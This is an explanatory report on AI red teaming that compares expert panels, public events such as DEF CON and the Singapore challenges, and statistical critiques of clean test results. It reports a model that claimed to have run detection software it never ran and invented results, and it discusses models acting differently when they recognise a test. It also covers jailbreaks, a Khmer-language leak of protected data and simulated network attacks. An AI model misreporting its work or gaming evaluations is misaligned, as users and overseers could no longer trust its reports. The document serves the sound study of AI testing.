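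The second benchmark is version 0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI. Researchers from industry and universities divided possible harms into 13 hazard categories. They built the tests around specific uses of a model and "personas", or kinds of user, because the same answer may be fine for one person and harmful to another. They also made the grading system open, so that others could see how a model got its grade and adapt the system to different uses. The specialists' main contribution was to define the harms, so that people testing different models would use each category in the same way. Cebrian and colleagues caution that such a benchmark takes a lot of work to keep up to date and may miss the complexity of real use.

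Both tests are now mainly of historical interest. MLCommons followed version 0.5 with a fuller benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. Tests of dangerous knowledge, by contrast, have become too easy for models. By December 2025, AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By then, developers had begun to report results on tests closer to laboratory work, such as SecureBio's virology problems.

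Cebrian and colleagues base their praise for expert groups' rigour on three main examples. One is a study in which participants played bioterrorists, and the other two, WMDP and the MLCommons benchmark, are fixed tests that anyone can repeat. A specialist's week of open-ended probing may go just as deep as those tests, but it isn't rigorous in the same sense.

### A simulated attack on a company network

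Some expert-built tests need facilities that few organisations have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. It previously relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that even the hardest of these challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

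AISI's specialists built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. Evaluators can therefore measure how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. It gave models up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) for each attempt.

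In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI published further results in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Month of report | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given as a number |
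| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given as a number |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial systems, provides better evidence that the newer version was stronger. No model had solved it before, and the newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower also shows why it helps to have the designers interpret the results. When Mythos Preview failed there in April, AISI's staff saw that it had got stuck in the office part of the network, so they could learn little from the failure about its ability to attack industrial systems. An outsider might have concluded that the model was bad at such attacks.

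AISI also qualified the model's successes, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The designers did not plant any route for an attacker to find. In December, AISI's *GPT-6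 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Zero Energy had stronger defences than The Last Ones, but still had no security team watching the network. AISI also discovered that a configuration error had given the models an easier start than intended. So even a test built by specialists and checked by a government agency can contain a significant mistake. AISI deserves credit for disclosing the error, which would have been very hard to spot from outside.

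### Handling secret material

Testers may need things that a developer or government can't make public. For example, AISI tested the two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and no responsible organiser could offer those versions to thousands of people at a public event.

The findings can be sensitive too. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known way past a model's safeguards could speed up misuse, and recommend strictly controlling who has access to the material. An organiser can do this with a small group whose members it knows by name. On open forums, people often share the weaknesses they find in a form that others can use and improve. Cebrian and colleagues also cite evidence that sensitive prompts have moved from public forums to more private spaces, where developers are less likely to see them.

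Anthropic's work on national security risks depended on this kind of trust. According to *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, the most important starting point was working with specialists who had decades of experience. They found that models might soon pose risks to national security if developers took no precautions, but that precautions could reduce those risks substantially. Anthropic shared the findings with governments and other AI developers. Its 2024 comparison of methods adds that much of the expertise needed for such risks lies inside government agencies. Officials with security clearance can presumably compare a model's answer with classified information, which no outside tester can do, but everyone else has to take their conclusions largely on trust.

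### Anthropic's comparison of testing methods

Anthropic has used all the main kinds of testers, and in a 2024 comparison it described them as suited to different situations. It recommends specialists for threats that could severely harm people or society, because they better understand complex problems that depend on context. It uses the term fairly broadly, and in a project with two Singaporean organisations the relevant expertise was knowledge of local concerns and of English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its red teaming is in English and from a US perspective, so its experts can miss problems that arise in other languages and countries.

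Anthropic used paid crowdworkers for its first red teaming research, in mid-2022. It had not yet released Claude, and there were few standards for testing language models, so it let the workers decide which attacks to try. It later provided a model for the public event at DEF CON and was impressed by the participants' enthusiasm and creativity.

Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) notes that crowd and community methods had the longest lists of benefits relative to challenges in Anthropic's comparison. Many of those benefits, such as education, went to the participants or the public. Anthropic thought these methods offered much more breadth than depth in finding problems.

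Anthropic's test development also starts with experts, who describe a threat and probe the model informally. A language model later generates hundreds or thousands of variations on their prompts, much as at OpenAI. If the experts misjudge the threat, the automated tests will probably repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

The main problem raised in the comparison was the lack of common standards. Developers used different techniques to test for the same threat, and applied the same technique in different ways, which made it hard to compare the safety of their models. Anthropic called for technical standards, certification of professional red teamers, public funding for independent testers and access for vetted outside groups.

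Anthropic's actions since then have mostly fit that advice. In 2026 it hosted METR staff as embedded evaluators and acknowledged that standards for outside evaluators were still unsettled. Its refusal to give the British institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 is harder to reconcile with its earlier support for government testing, but one refusal is not much evidence that Anthropic has changed its mind about the value of experts.

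### The shortage of qualified judges

Supporters of expert testing, including Ahmad and colleagues, concede that judging a model's output takes more knowledge as models improve. This weakens the argument that experts can tell a correct answer from a convincing one, because a PhD in the right subject may no longer be enough. Researchers may still be able to judge a laboratory protocol written by a model that beats them on a knowledge test, but fewer people will probably be able to catch the model's mistakes reliably.

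Cybersecurity already has a version of this problem. Besides its ranges, AISI has a set of shorter tasks, whose difficulty it measures by how long human experts take. It has timed experts on just over a third of these tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for these. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, so AISI can no longer use the tasks to find where the model's abilities end. It would need longer tasks, and skilled people willing to spend days on each one to provide a comparison.

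Getting past safeguards also takes more expert time than it used to. The British government's December 2025 summary of AISI's work reports that AISI's red teamers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. The safeguards have become stronger, but as a result the same number of experts can test less in a week.

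The shortage matters less where success is easy to check. On Zero Energy, the model had to obtain a particular administrator's credentials, and AISI could verify that without following every step the model took. The only comparable check on a biological protocol is to carry out the experiment, which may be too dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automated red teaming will take over routine work and free people for the most valuable cases. That would help with the volume of testing, but the remaining cases would be those the fewest people are qualified to judge.

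## The case for crowds and user communities

Supporters of public testing want more people to have a say in what counts as a fault. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI systems, ran the 2023 DEF CON exercise with the nonprofit SeedAI and the AI Village, a community of hackers interested in AI. In a transparency report, whose executive summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers objected that developers who test behind closed doors decide both what their model should do and whether it does it. They wanted to put the people who will live with the technology at the centre.

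Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the argument at greater length in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, published by the research institute Data & Society. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. They think these events still give the public too little power, because people can only judge systems that a company has already built.

Neither group wants to abolish expert testing, but both doubt that a panel chosen by the developer is enough.

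### More languages, places and everyday uses

A member of the public may test something that no organiser would have listed. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes Carlos Moreno, who came to the 2023 event from Oklahoma, where a recent state law addressed the teaching of history. He decided to see how Oklahoma students might use chatbots to deal with conflicts over that teaching.

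The same argument applies to languages. In November 2024 the Singapore government and Humane Intelligence held a red teaming challenge because, according to University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), most existing work focused on the West, while harmful content differs between cultures. IMDA, Singapore's media and digital technology authority, organised a second challenge in 2026. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) describes one test in which a model revealed protected information in English after 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, but did so immediately when asked a simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This was a single test, and a developer could have got the same result by hiring a Khmer speaker, but only if it had known to check Khmer.

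Recruiting testers for everyday use is harder. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users", because red teamers act like adversaries. Another said that people testing a product are not going about their daily lives, so they learn little about which faults matter in practice. For example, if an image generator draws only white women when asked for nurses, that may not matter much if nobody asks it for nurses.

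Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge held in July 2023, asked people to find harmless-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. For example, a request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people. A tester trying to think like an attacker might not have tried that request.

### Harms that affected people recognise

Almost everyone will call it a fault if a model leaks private information, but people disagree much more about whether an answer is fair or insulting, and technical expertise doesn't settle the question. Singh and colleagues therefore want evaluators to start from people's everyday experiences of harm. The organisers of the 2023 event also thought that bias depends heavily on context, and that structured feedback from a large audience could supply some of that context.

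Several projects have taken testing to particular communities. In the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, SeedAI and Black Tech Street combined red teaming with practical uses of AI in Black life. Schwartz and colleagues, some of whom work at Humane Intelligence, describe a procedure from the Alan Turing Institute that first identifies the groups a system is most likely to harm. Those groups can then help evaluate the system throughout its development.

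This is a good argument for asking affected people, but the evidence is mostly examples. Singh and colleagues do not count how many harms affected people found that specialists missed. A large crowd may also include few of the people a system affects most, especially if they have to travel to a hacker conference to take part.

### Assumptions that experts share

Knowing how models usually fail helps testers decide where to look, but Singh and colleagues warn that it can make them complacent and keep them looking for faults they already know. If a panel's members have read the same papers and worked on the same projects, adding another member may not help much.

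The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, makes this criticism more bluntly. It accuses specialists in "trust and safety", the field concerned with abuse of online services, of "groupthink". Its main example is a model that could analyse images, which GDELT tested by asking whether pictures were deepfakes. The model labelled real pictures of some politicians as fake, and fake pictures of others as real. It also claimed to have run detection software that it had not run, and made up the results.

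GDELT reported the problem, and the company treated it as urgent. According to GDELT, both sides were surprised to learn that a large group of academics, consultants and trust-and-safety specialists had already examined this scenario and concluded that it could never happen. None of them had tried asking whether an image was fake for a range of politicians and topics. GDELT says it found the fault with its own basic tests in less than a minute.

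This is one observer's account, and outsiders cannot check it because GDELT names neither the company nor the model. GDELT is also an experienced user with a prepared set of tests, so the story is weak evidence of what the general public would find. If it is accurate, it mainly shows the value of one outsider with different habits. GDELT recommends that companies work more closely with people who use models on real material every day.

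### Reports from users

Users can report a fault as soon as they encounter it, even if it appears only after release. Singh and colleagues describe how web companies in the mid-2000s began to release new versions faster, tested them less beforehand and relied more on users to find faults. By the early 2010s, companies such as Google and Facebook had "bug bounty" programmes that paid outsiders for reporting security problems.

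*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to AI before ChatGPT existed. A failure report is a user's short description of how or why a system went wrong. Because AI systems also make random mistakes, developers need many similar reports to identify a systematic failure, meaning a type of case in which the system is wrong much more often than usual.

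To test this, Cabrera and colleagues trained a model to detect whether people in photographs were wearing glasses, which it did with more than 99% accuracy. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform described why it had failed in particular cases, and a program called Deblinder displayed similar descriptions close together. Ten AI practitioners used Deblinder to look for patterns and check them against further examples. They found consistent failures, and the model improved when the researchers retrained it with more data of the kinds it had failed on.

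The workers in this study were not real users of the system, though a developer could collect reports from real users in the same way. The method works only when users understand the input and can see the output directly, which is a more serious limitation for chatbots. Anybody can see whether a person is wearing glasses, but someone who asks a chatbot about tenancy law may not notice a wrong answer and so won't report it.

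People share model failures on forums without being asked. Singh and colleagues cite Xinyue Shen and colleagues, who collected jailbreak prompts from various social media sites. Their collection, which Cebrian and colleagues also cite, contains more than 1,400 prompts gathered over a year, or between three and four a day. No panel of experts could easily keep up that pace for a year. However, the total overstates the number of separate weaknesses if many of the prompts are variations on one another, and the developer may not see a prompt posted on a forum.

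Reporting buttons in the product send complaints directly to the developer but convey less information. Singh and colleagues note that on social media these buttons reduce a complaint to a preset category, such as harassment, and that organised groups can abuse them. Schwartz and colleagues write that many organisations lack the skills to turn user reviews into product changes.

### DEF CON 2023

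In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Alan Mislove, then a White House official, described the 2023 event as the first public test of its kind. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the organisers shared the results with the White House and the Congressional AI Caucus.

Participants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges, laid out like the board in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* They tested eight models over two and a half days. They submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded at a challenge. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that there were seven judges.

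The organisers' slides of initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702. If the judges shared the work equally, each reviewed more than 900 submissions. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but the rate calculated from these totals is 42.3%.

The transparency report sorted the challenges into four categories: factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false legal information. These rates are the shares of submissions that judges accepted. Participants submitted only the conversations they considered successful, so the rates do not measure how often the models made mistakes.

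Successful attempts were often hard to distinguish from normal use. When people mention their opinions and circumstances to a chatbot, as they would in conversation, it may produce what they want to hear, even if it is false. An innocent user can therefore cause the same failure as a hacker. The organisers also found that the models generally did not make hostile users more extreme, although they tended to match the harmfulness of what the user had written. In a few cases they calmed the conversation.

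The event could not show which company's model was safest. The organisers did not label the data by company, and the products were not comparable anyway, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others complete systems with additional safeguards.

The number of conversations also varied a lot between challenges, as these six examples show.

| Challenge | Conversations |
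|---|---|
| Make the model reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 |
| Make it get maths wrong | 1,668 |
| Persuade it to grant administrator rights at a fictional company | 1,378 |
| Find a harmful task that it does in another language but not in English | 414 |
| Get false information about citizens' rights | 275 |
| Show that it overcorrects when asked about a minority group | 191 |

Participants seem to have preferred the challenges that resembled puzzles, although some challenges may just have taken more attempts. Only 2.4% of conversations belonged to the challenge on other languages, so even with more than 2,000 testers, the event did little of the language testing that supporters consider a main advantage of a crowd.

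### DEF CON 2024

At the 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, hackers had to show that a model did not behave as its documentation claimed, rather than work through a list of challenges. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and prepared 200 "flaw reports". The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 set aside for prizes.

The model was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with a filter called WildGuard. The organisers deliberately made the claims in the documentation too ambitious. One was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, which a single bad answer could not disprove. A hacker had to show that the model failed more often than the documentation allowed, or that it was unsuitable for a use the documentation seemed to permit. The judges considered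 whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation.

Many hackers submitted single examples because they were used to security contests, in which one successful attack is enough. During the first day, the judges began offering $50 for an interesting example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The smaller prizes kept people motivated but also encouraged them to produce jailbreaks in bulk, so at the end of that day the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. The change annoyed one security engineer, but after several discussions with the judges he learned to demonstrate more general failures. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total payout.

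Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a Georgetown University policy research centre, won the prize for the best single submission. He noticed that the documentation did not mention legal advice, and remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble after using ChatGPT for research. He asked OLMo about laws that did not exist, and it described them as if they were real. His first report contained eight prompts. The judges asked for 20, so he submitted 12 more.

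The developer then changed the documentation to say the model was not suitable for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to make such harm much less likely among responsible users. The change would not help users who never read the documentation, since the model had not changed.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* praises the event's emphasis on process and rigour as a step in the right direction. The winning report is weaker evidence for the wisdom of crowds than it appears, because Shea-Blymyer was a specialist in AI policy who had tested neural networks. A developer could reasonably have recruited him for an expert group. But he was not a lawyer, and the open format let him choose a subject that the developer had not asked anyone to test.

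### Who can judge the reports

At the 2024 event, a panel from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the hackers' reports on site over two days. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 decisions to a small peer review. The panel began with quick checks and returned most reports at that stage because the flaw was not significant enough. The software had recorded every prompt and answer, so hackers could not hide attempts that contradicted their claims. In several cases, spot checks showed that the data did not support the hacker's argument.

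The panel also had to judge many different subjects. Its members worked on language models, AI safety, computer security and law, and they could consult other specialists at the event. They used outside sources to check, for example, whether a chemical was dangerous or illegal. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions. Whether others were harmful depended on the country. For example, some depictions of religious figures are illegal in one place and celebrated in another. On the second day, the organisers required all submissions to be in English because the judges had trouble with languages such as Japanese and Korean.

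McGregor and colleagues admit that the panel probably coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. This is a serious problem for the case for crowds, because a more varied crowd would send in more varied reports, and each would need a judge who knew the relevant subject, language or culture. Public testing can reduce a developer's need for experts to find faults, but it increases the need for experts to assess them. Shea-Blymyer reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that developers consult a panel of lawyers both when they want a model to give legal advice and when they want it to refuse.

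McGregor and colleagues suggest that if a developer cannot judge reports about a particular use, it should consider prohibiting that use. This would be a strict rule for a general-purpose model, because few developers could assemble people able to judge reports about everything their customers do.

The panel also discovered during the event that WildGuard was more permissive than intended. When the filter detected a problem, it should have guaranteed a refusal, but it only prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse. Many reports therefore resulted from how the organisers had connected the two programs. The judges had an interest in the result, since they represented the developer and its partner. To balance this, volunteers took the hackers' side and helped them improve their reports.

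### Drawbacks that supporters accept

Duplicate reports waste the judges' time. To reduce them, McGregor and colleagues propose a public list of successful reports, which would also show newcomers what a good one looks like. Cabrera and colleagues see an advantage in repetition, because many independent reports of the same failure are evidence that it is systematic. Repetition is more useful as evidence when people report faults they happen to meet than when they can earn money by repeating a successful trick. Judges must also decide which reports to read first, and Cebrian and colleagues have simulated the long-term effects of that choice.

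The uneven quality of submissions was a problem in 2024, and individual coaching helped. For larger online events, McGregor and colleagues recommend clearer instructions and a reputation system that filters submissions by each person's past success. Such a system would save work but favour experienced hackers over the newcomers whom public testing is supposed to attract.

Skewed participation is hard to avoid at a hacker conference in Las Vegas. SeedAI flew in students for the 2023 event, and Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that 220 community college students from 18 states took part. They made up about a tenth of the participants. The events in Tulsa and Singapore went further and took the testing to different groups of people.

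Prizes can attract a lot of effort and also direct it. In spring 2025 Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and about 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. The contest covered 44 harmful behaviours chosen by the organisers, so it was a poor way to discover a harm that nobody had thought of. The 2024 DEF CON event left the subject open and paid more for systematic evidence, but most hackers still tried to get past the filter. Their interests and habits, as well as the prizes, seem to have influenced what they tried.

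**Secret or dangerous subjects** are the drawback that supporters answer least well. The organisers of the 2023 event accept that closed testing is sometimes necessary for security and to protect intellectual property, and none of their 21 challenges concerned biological or chemical weapons. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a flaw can help attackers as well as users. They favour coordinated disclosure and legal protection for independent testers. But an open event cannot easily keep dangerous subjects out. Shea-Blymyer's first successful submission in 2024 was about a bioterror attack, and the judges paid him for it. OLMo was less advanced than GPT-4, so the risk was probably small, but the same submission about a leading model in 2026 would be much more serious.

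## The case that red teaming proves less than its reports suggest

Most sceptics accept that red teaming finds real flaws but object to what developers and regulators conclude from it, especially when testers find little or nothing. The objection applies equally to a panel of virologists and a hall full of hackers, because either group can try only a small part of what a model's users will try.

### The charge of "security theater"

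The best-known statement of this view is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Its lead author later ran the experiment on testers' instructions. The researchers studied public accounts of six exercises: the 2023 DEF CON event and developers' tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher and two versions of Claude. They also sorted 104 research papers by risk and method, and read the comments that companies, academics and others had sent to NIST.

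The exercises described as red teaming differed widely in purpose, model access and length. A few had a specific purpose, such as investigating risks to national security, but more often the organisers wanted to find "harmful" behaviour of any kind. Most testers used the model through an API, while some experts also got versions without safeguards. Crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Two developers kept testing for six or seven months before release.

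All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers proposed or made fixes, but often described them in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. Feffer and colleagues feared that red teaming could turn into "approval-stamping", in which a company cites the exercise as reassurance without disclosing what it found or fixed. They also argued that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders who might recommend it cannot enforce it.

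"Security theater" means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues applied the phrase to the habit of offering red teaming as an answer to every possible risk, not to all red teaming.

Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Only 19 dealt solely with "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private data, which nearly everyone considers unacceptable. Much of the research therefore counted successes using a definition of harm that reasonable people might reject.

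Six exercises are a small sample, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they disclose. Judging red teaming's influence by whether developers withhold models is also a strict test, since a developer that fixes a flaw before release has acted on the finding too.

### What has changed since 2024

Test results now have a more formal role. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated their safety frameworks, which describe how each company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Evaluators also have more advice on reporting. In addition to the STREAM checklist, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that they state the assumptions linking the behaviour they observed to the risk that concerns them.

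Majumdar and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI red teams still concentrated on faults in finished models and rarely questioned earlier decisions, such as whether a problem needed AI. They wrote that without a process for tracking and fixing the faults found, and for checking the fixes, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

### How much a clean result can show

Part of the sceptics' case is arithmetic. If a model fails in a share *p* of uses, its chance of passing all *n* independent, randomly chosen tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before that chance falls below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the "rule of three".

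After 300 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000 failures in a million similar uses.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to published sets of test prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes them all could still fail up to 0.57% of the time, or once in 174 uses. The largest of the eight sets Kaur compares has 2,100 prompts. The table shows how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every test.

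| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 tests | Chance of passing 2,100 tests | Chance of passing 10,000 tests | Tests needed to get the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur rejects the conclusion that safety tests are worthless. Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Clean results can therefore reveal a lot about common faults but very little about rare ones.

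Kaur also calculates that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The difference is small because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tests, so even one failure would suggest that the model fails less often than that.

Nobody has good figures for how often models give catastrophic help, and Kaur does not claim to. But if one of two models gave such help twice as often as the other, and the worse model's rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests of one model would not halve the odds that it was the worse of the two. Developers would then need a different kind of evidence.

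### Why a hundred expert prompts may count as one trial

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but tests in red teaming are rarely independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts usually bases each one on the previous answer. If her initial idea is wrong, all hundred may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. For a second trial, someone who does not know what the first person tried would have to start from scratch.

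If 20 experts each ran a separate campaign and found nothing, the upper bound on the chance that another expert of the same kind would succeed would be about 14%. A developer could not use that figure to work out how many customers will encounter the fault.

One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts. Suppose an expert would get a dangerous answer 90% of the time from a model that has the dangerous ability, and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. If she fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Kaur estimates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to match this if the dangerous model failed once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often. But if the expert would get a dangerous answer from an acceptable model 85% of the time, her failure raises the odds by only half.

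These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate the 90%, a developer would have to let the expert test a model known to have the ability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether a search was thorough or had little chance of finding the ability.

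Fixed tests have a milder version of the problem because many of their prompts are variations on the same template. With 25 variations per template and a modest correlation between the answers, the prompts provide about 29% as much information as the same number of independent ones.

In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that on 4 of 328 prompts the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, and on one of the four prompts about half the answers were bad. Readers can't calculate from the card how often a user sending these prompts would get a bad answer. Kaur looked at nine such documents from developers of leading models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests.

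### Attackers, changed models and real use

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker looks for an unusual request that works, and can then reuse or share it. Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chance of success. If the true failure rate per attempt were 1%, which 300 clean tests cannot rule out, someone who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

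Kaur argues that finding no failures in a test sets no upper limit on failures in real use unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. The comparison is weak evidence about attackers, though, because the users were mostly ordinary people, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

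The result also applies only to the model version and setting tested, so an organisation can reuse the procedure in a new deployment but can't assume the earlier results still hold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents, recommends testing again after any change to the model, its prompt, its resources or the rules it works under.

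Running more tests does not necessarily help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If the model adopts the same cautious strategy whenever it suspects it is being evaluated, a thousand good answers may all result from that strategy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* leaves open how reliably future systems will be able to recognise a well-designed test.

Bengio and colleagues add that red teaming can miss whole classes of risk, and that the results depend on the team, its tools, the number of rounds and the instructions. They also point out that some risks arise only when a model interacts with other software, people and institutions. A team that tests the model by itself would not see them.

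Developers are trying to bring tests closer to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model is given the beginnings of past conversations, with identifying details removed, and writes the next reply. Evaluators then check those replies for problems. This should work well for everyday faults, since nobody has to guess what users will ask. The method is harder to apply when the model uses other software, because evaluators may have to reconstruct the state that software was in. It also cannot test attacks that nobody has tried yet, because past conversations don't contain them.

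A report can state any such gaps that remain. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) includes an invented example of a claim based on 2,400 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The accompanying statement discloses that nobody estimated the judge's error rate, measured the difference between the test and real use, or controlled for the model's awareness of being tested.

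### When two attack success rates can be compared

Reports often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are unsound. They hold that two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate, and if the measurements are accurate enough to support the comparison.

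Their main example is a published study that compared two methods of attacking the same version of Meta's Llama 2 model. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one, and concluded that its own was more effective. But it scored only one answer per harmful request for the established method, while for its own it generated 392 answers per request and scored the most promising one. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

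Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the study on two Llama 2 models. When they counted single answers, the success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings they tried. Most of the apparent improvement came from trying many times and counting the best result. In another experiment, they sent plain requests, with no attack method, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. A separate study had reported 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they raise doubts about how much the sophisticated methods added.

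Both ways of counting are valid, but it is a mistake to compare a result from one with a result from the other. A single attempt is a better guide to what happens when a user asks once, while the best of many attempts is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

Scoring errors can also make two equally safe models look different. Suppose testers attack each model 100 times, and 50 attacks really succeed against each. An automated judge makes 20 mistakes on each model. On the first, it misses 12 successes and counts 8 failures as successes, which gives a reported success rate of 46%. On the second, it misses 5 successes and counts 15 failures as successes, which gives 60%. The second model looks less safe, although the judge was equally accurate on both.

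The 46% and 60% come from a hypothetical example, but judges do make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Reports seldom give the judge's accuracy for each model tested.

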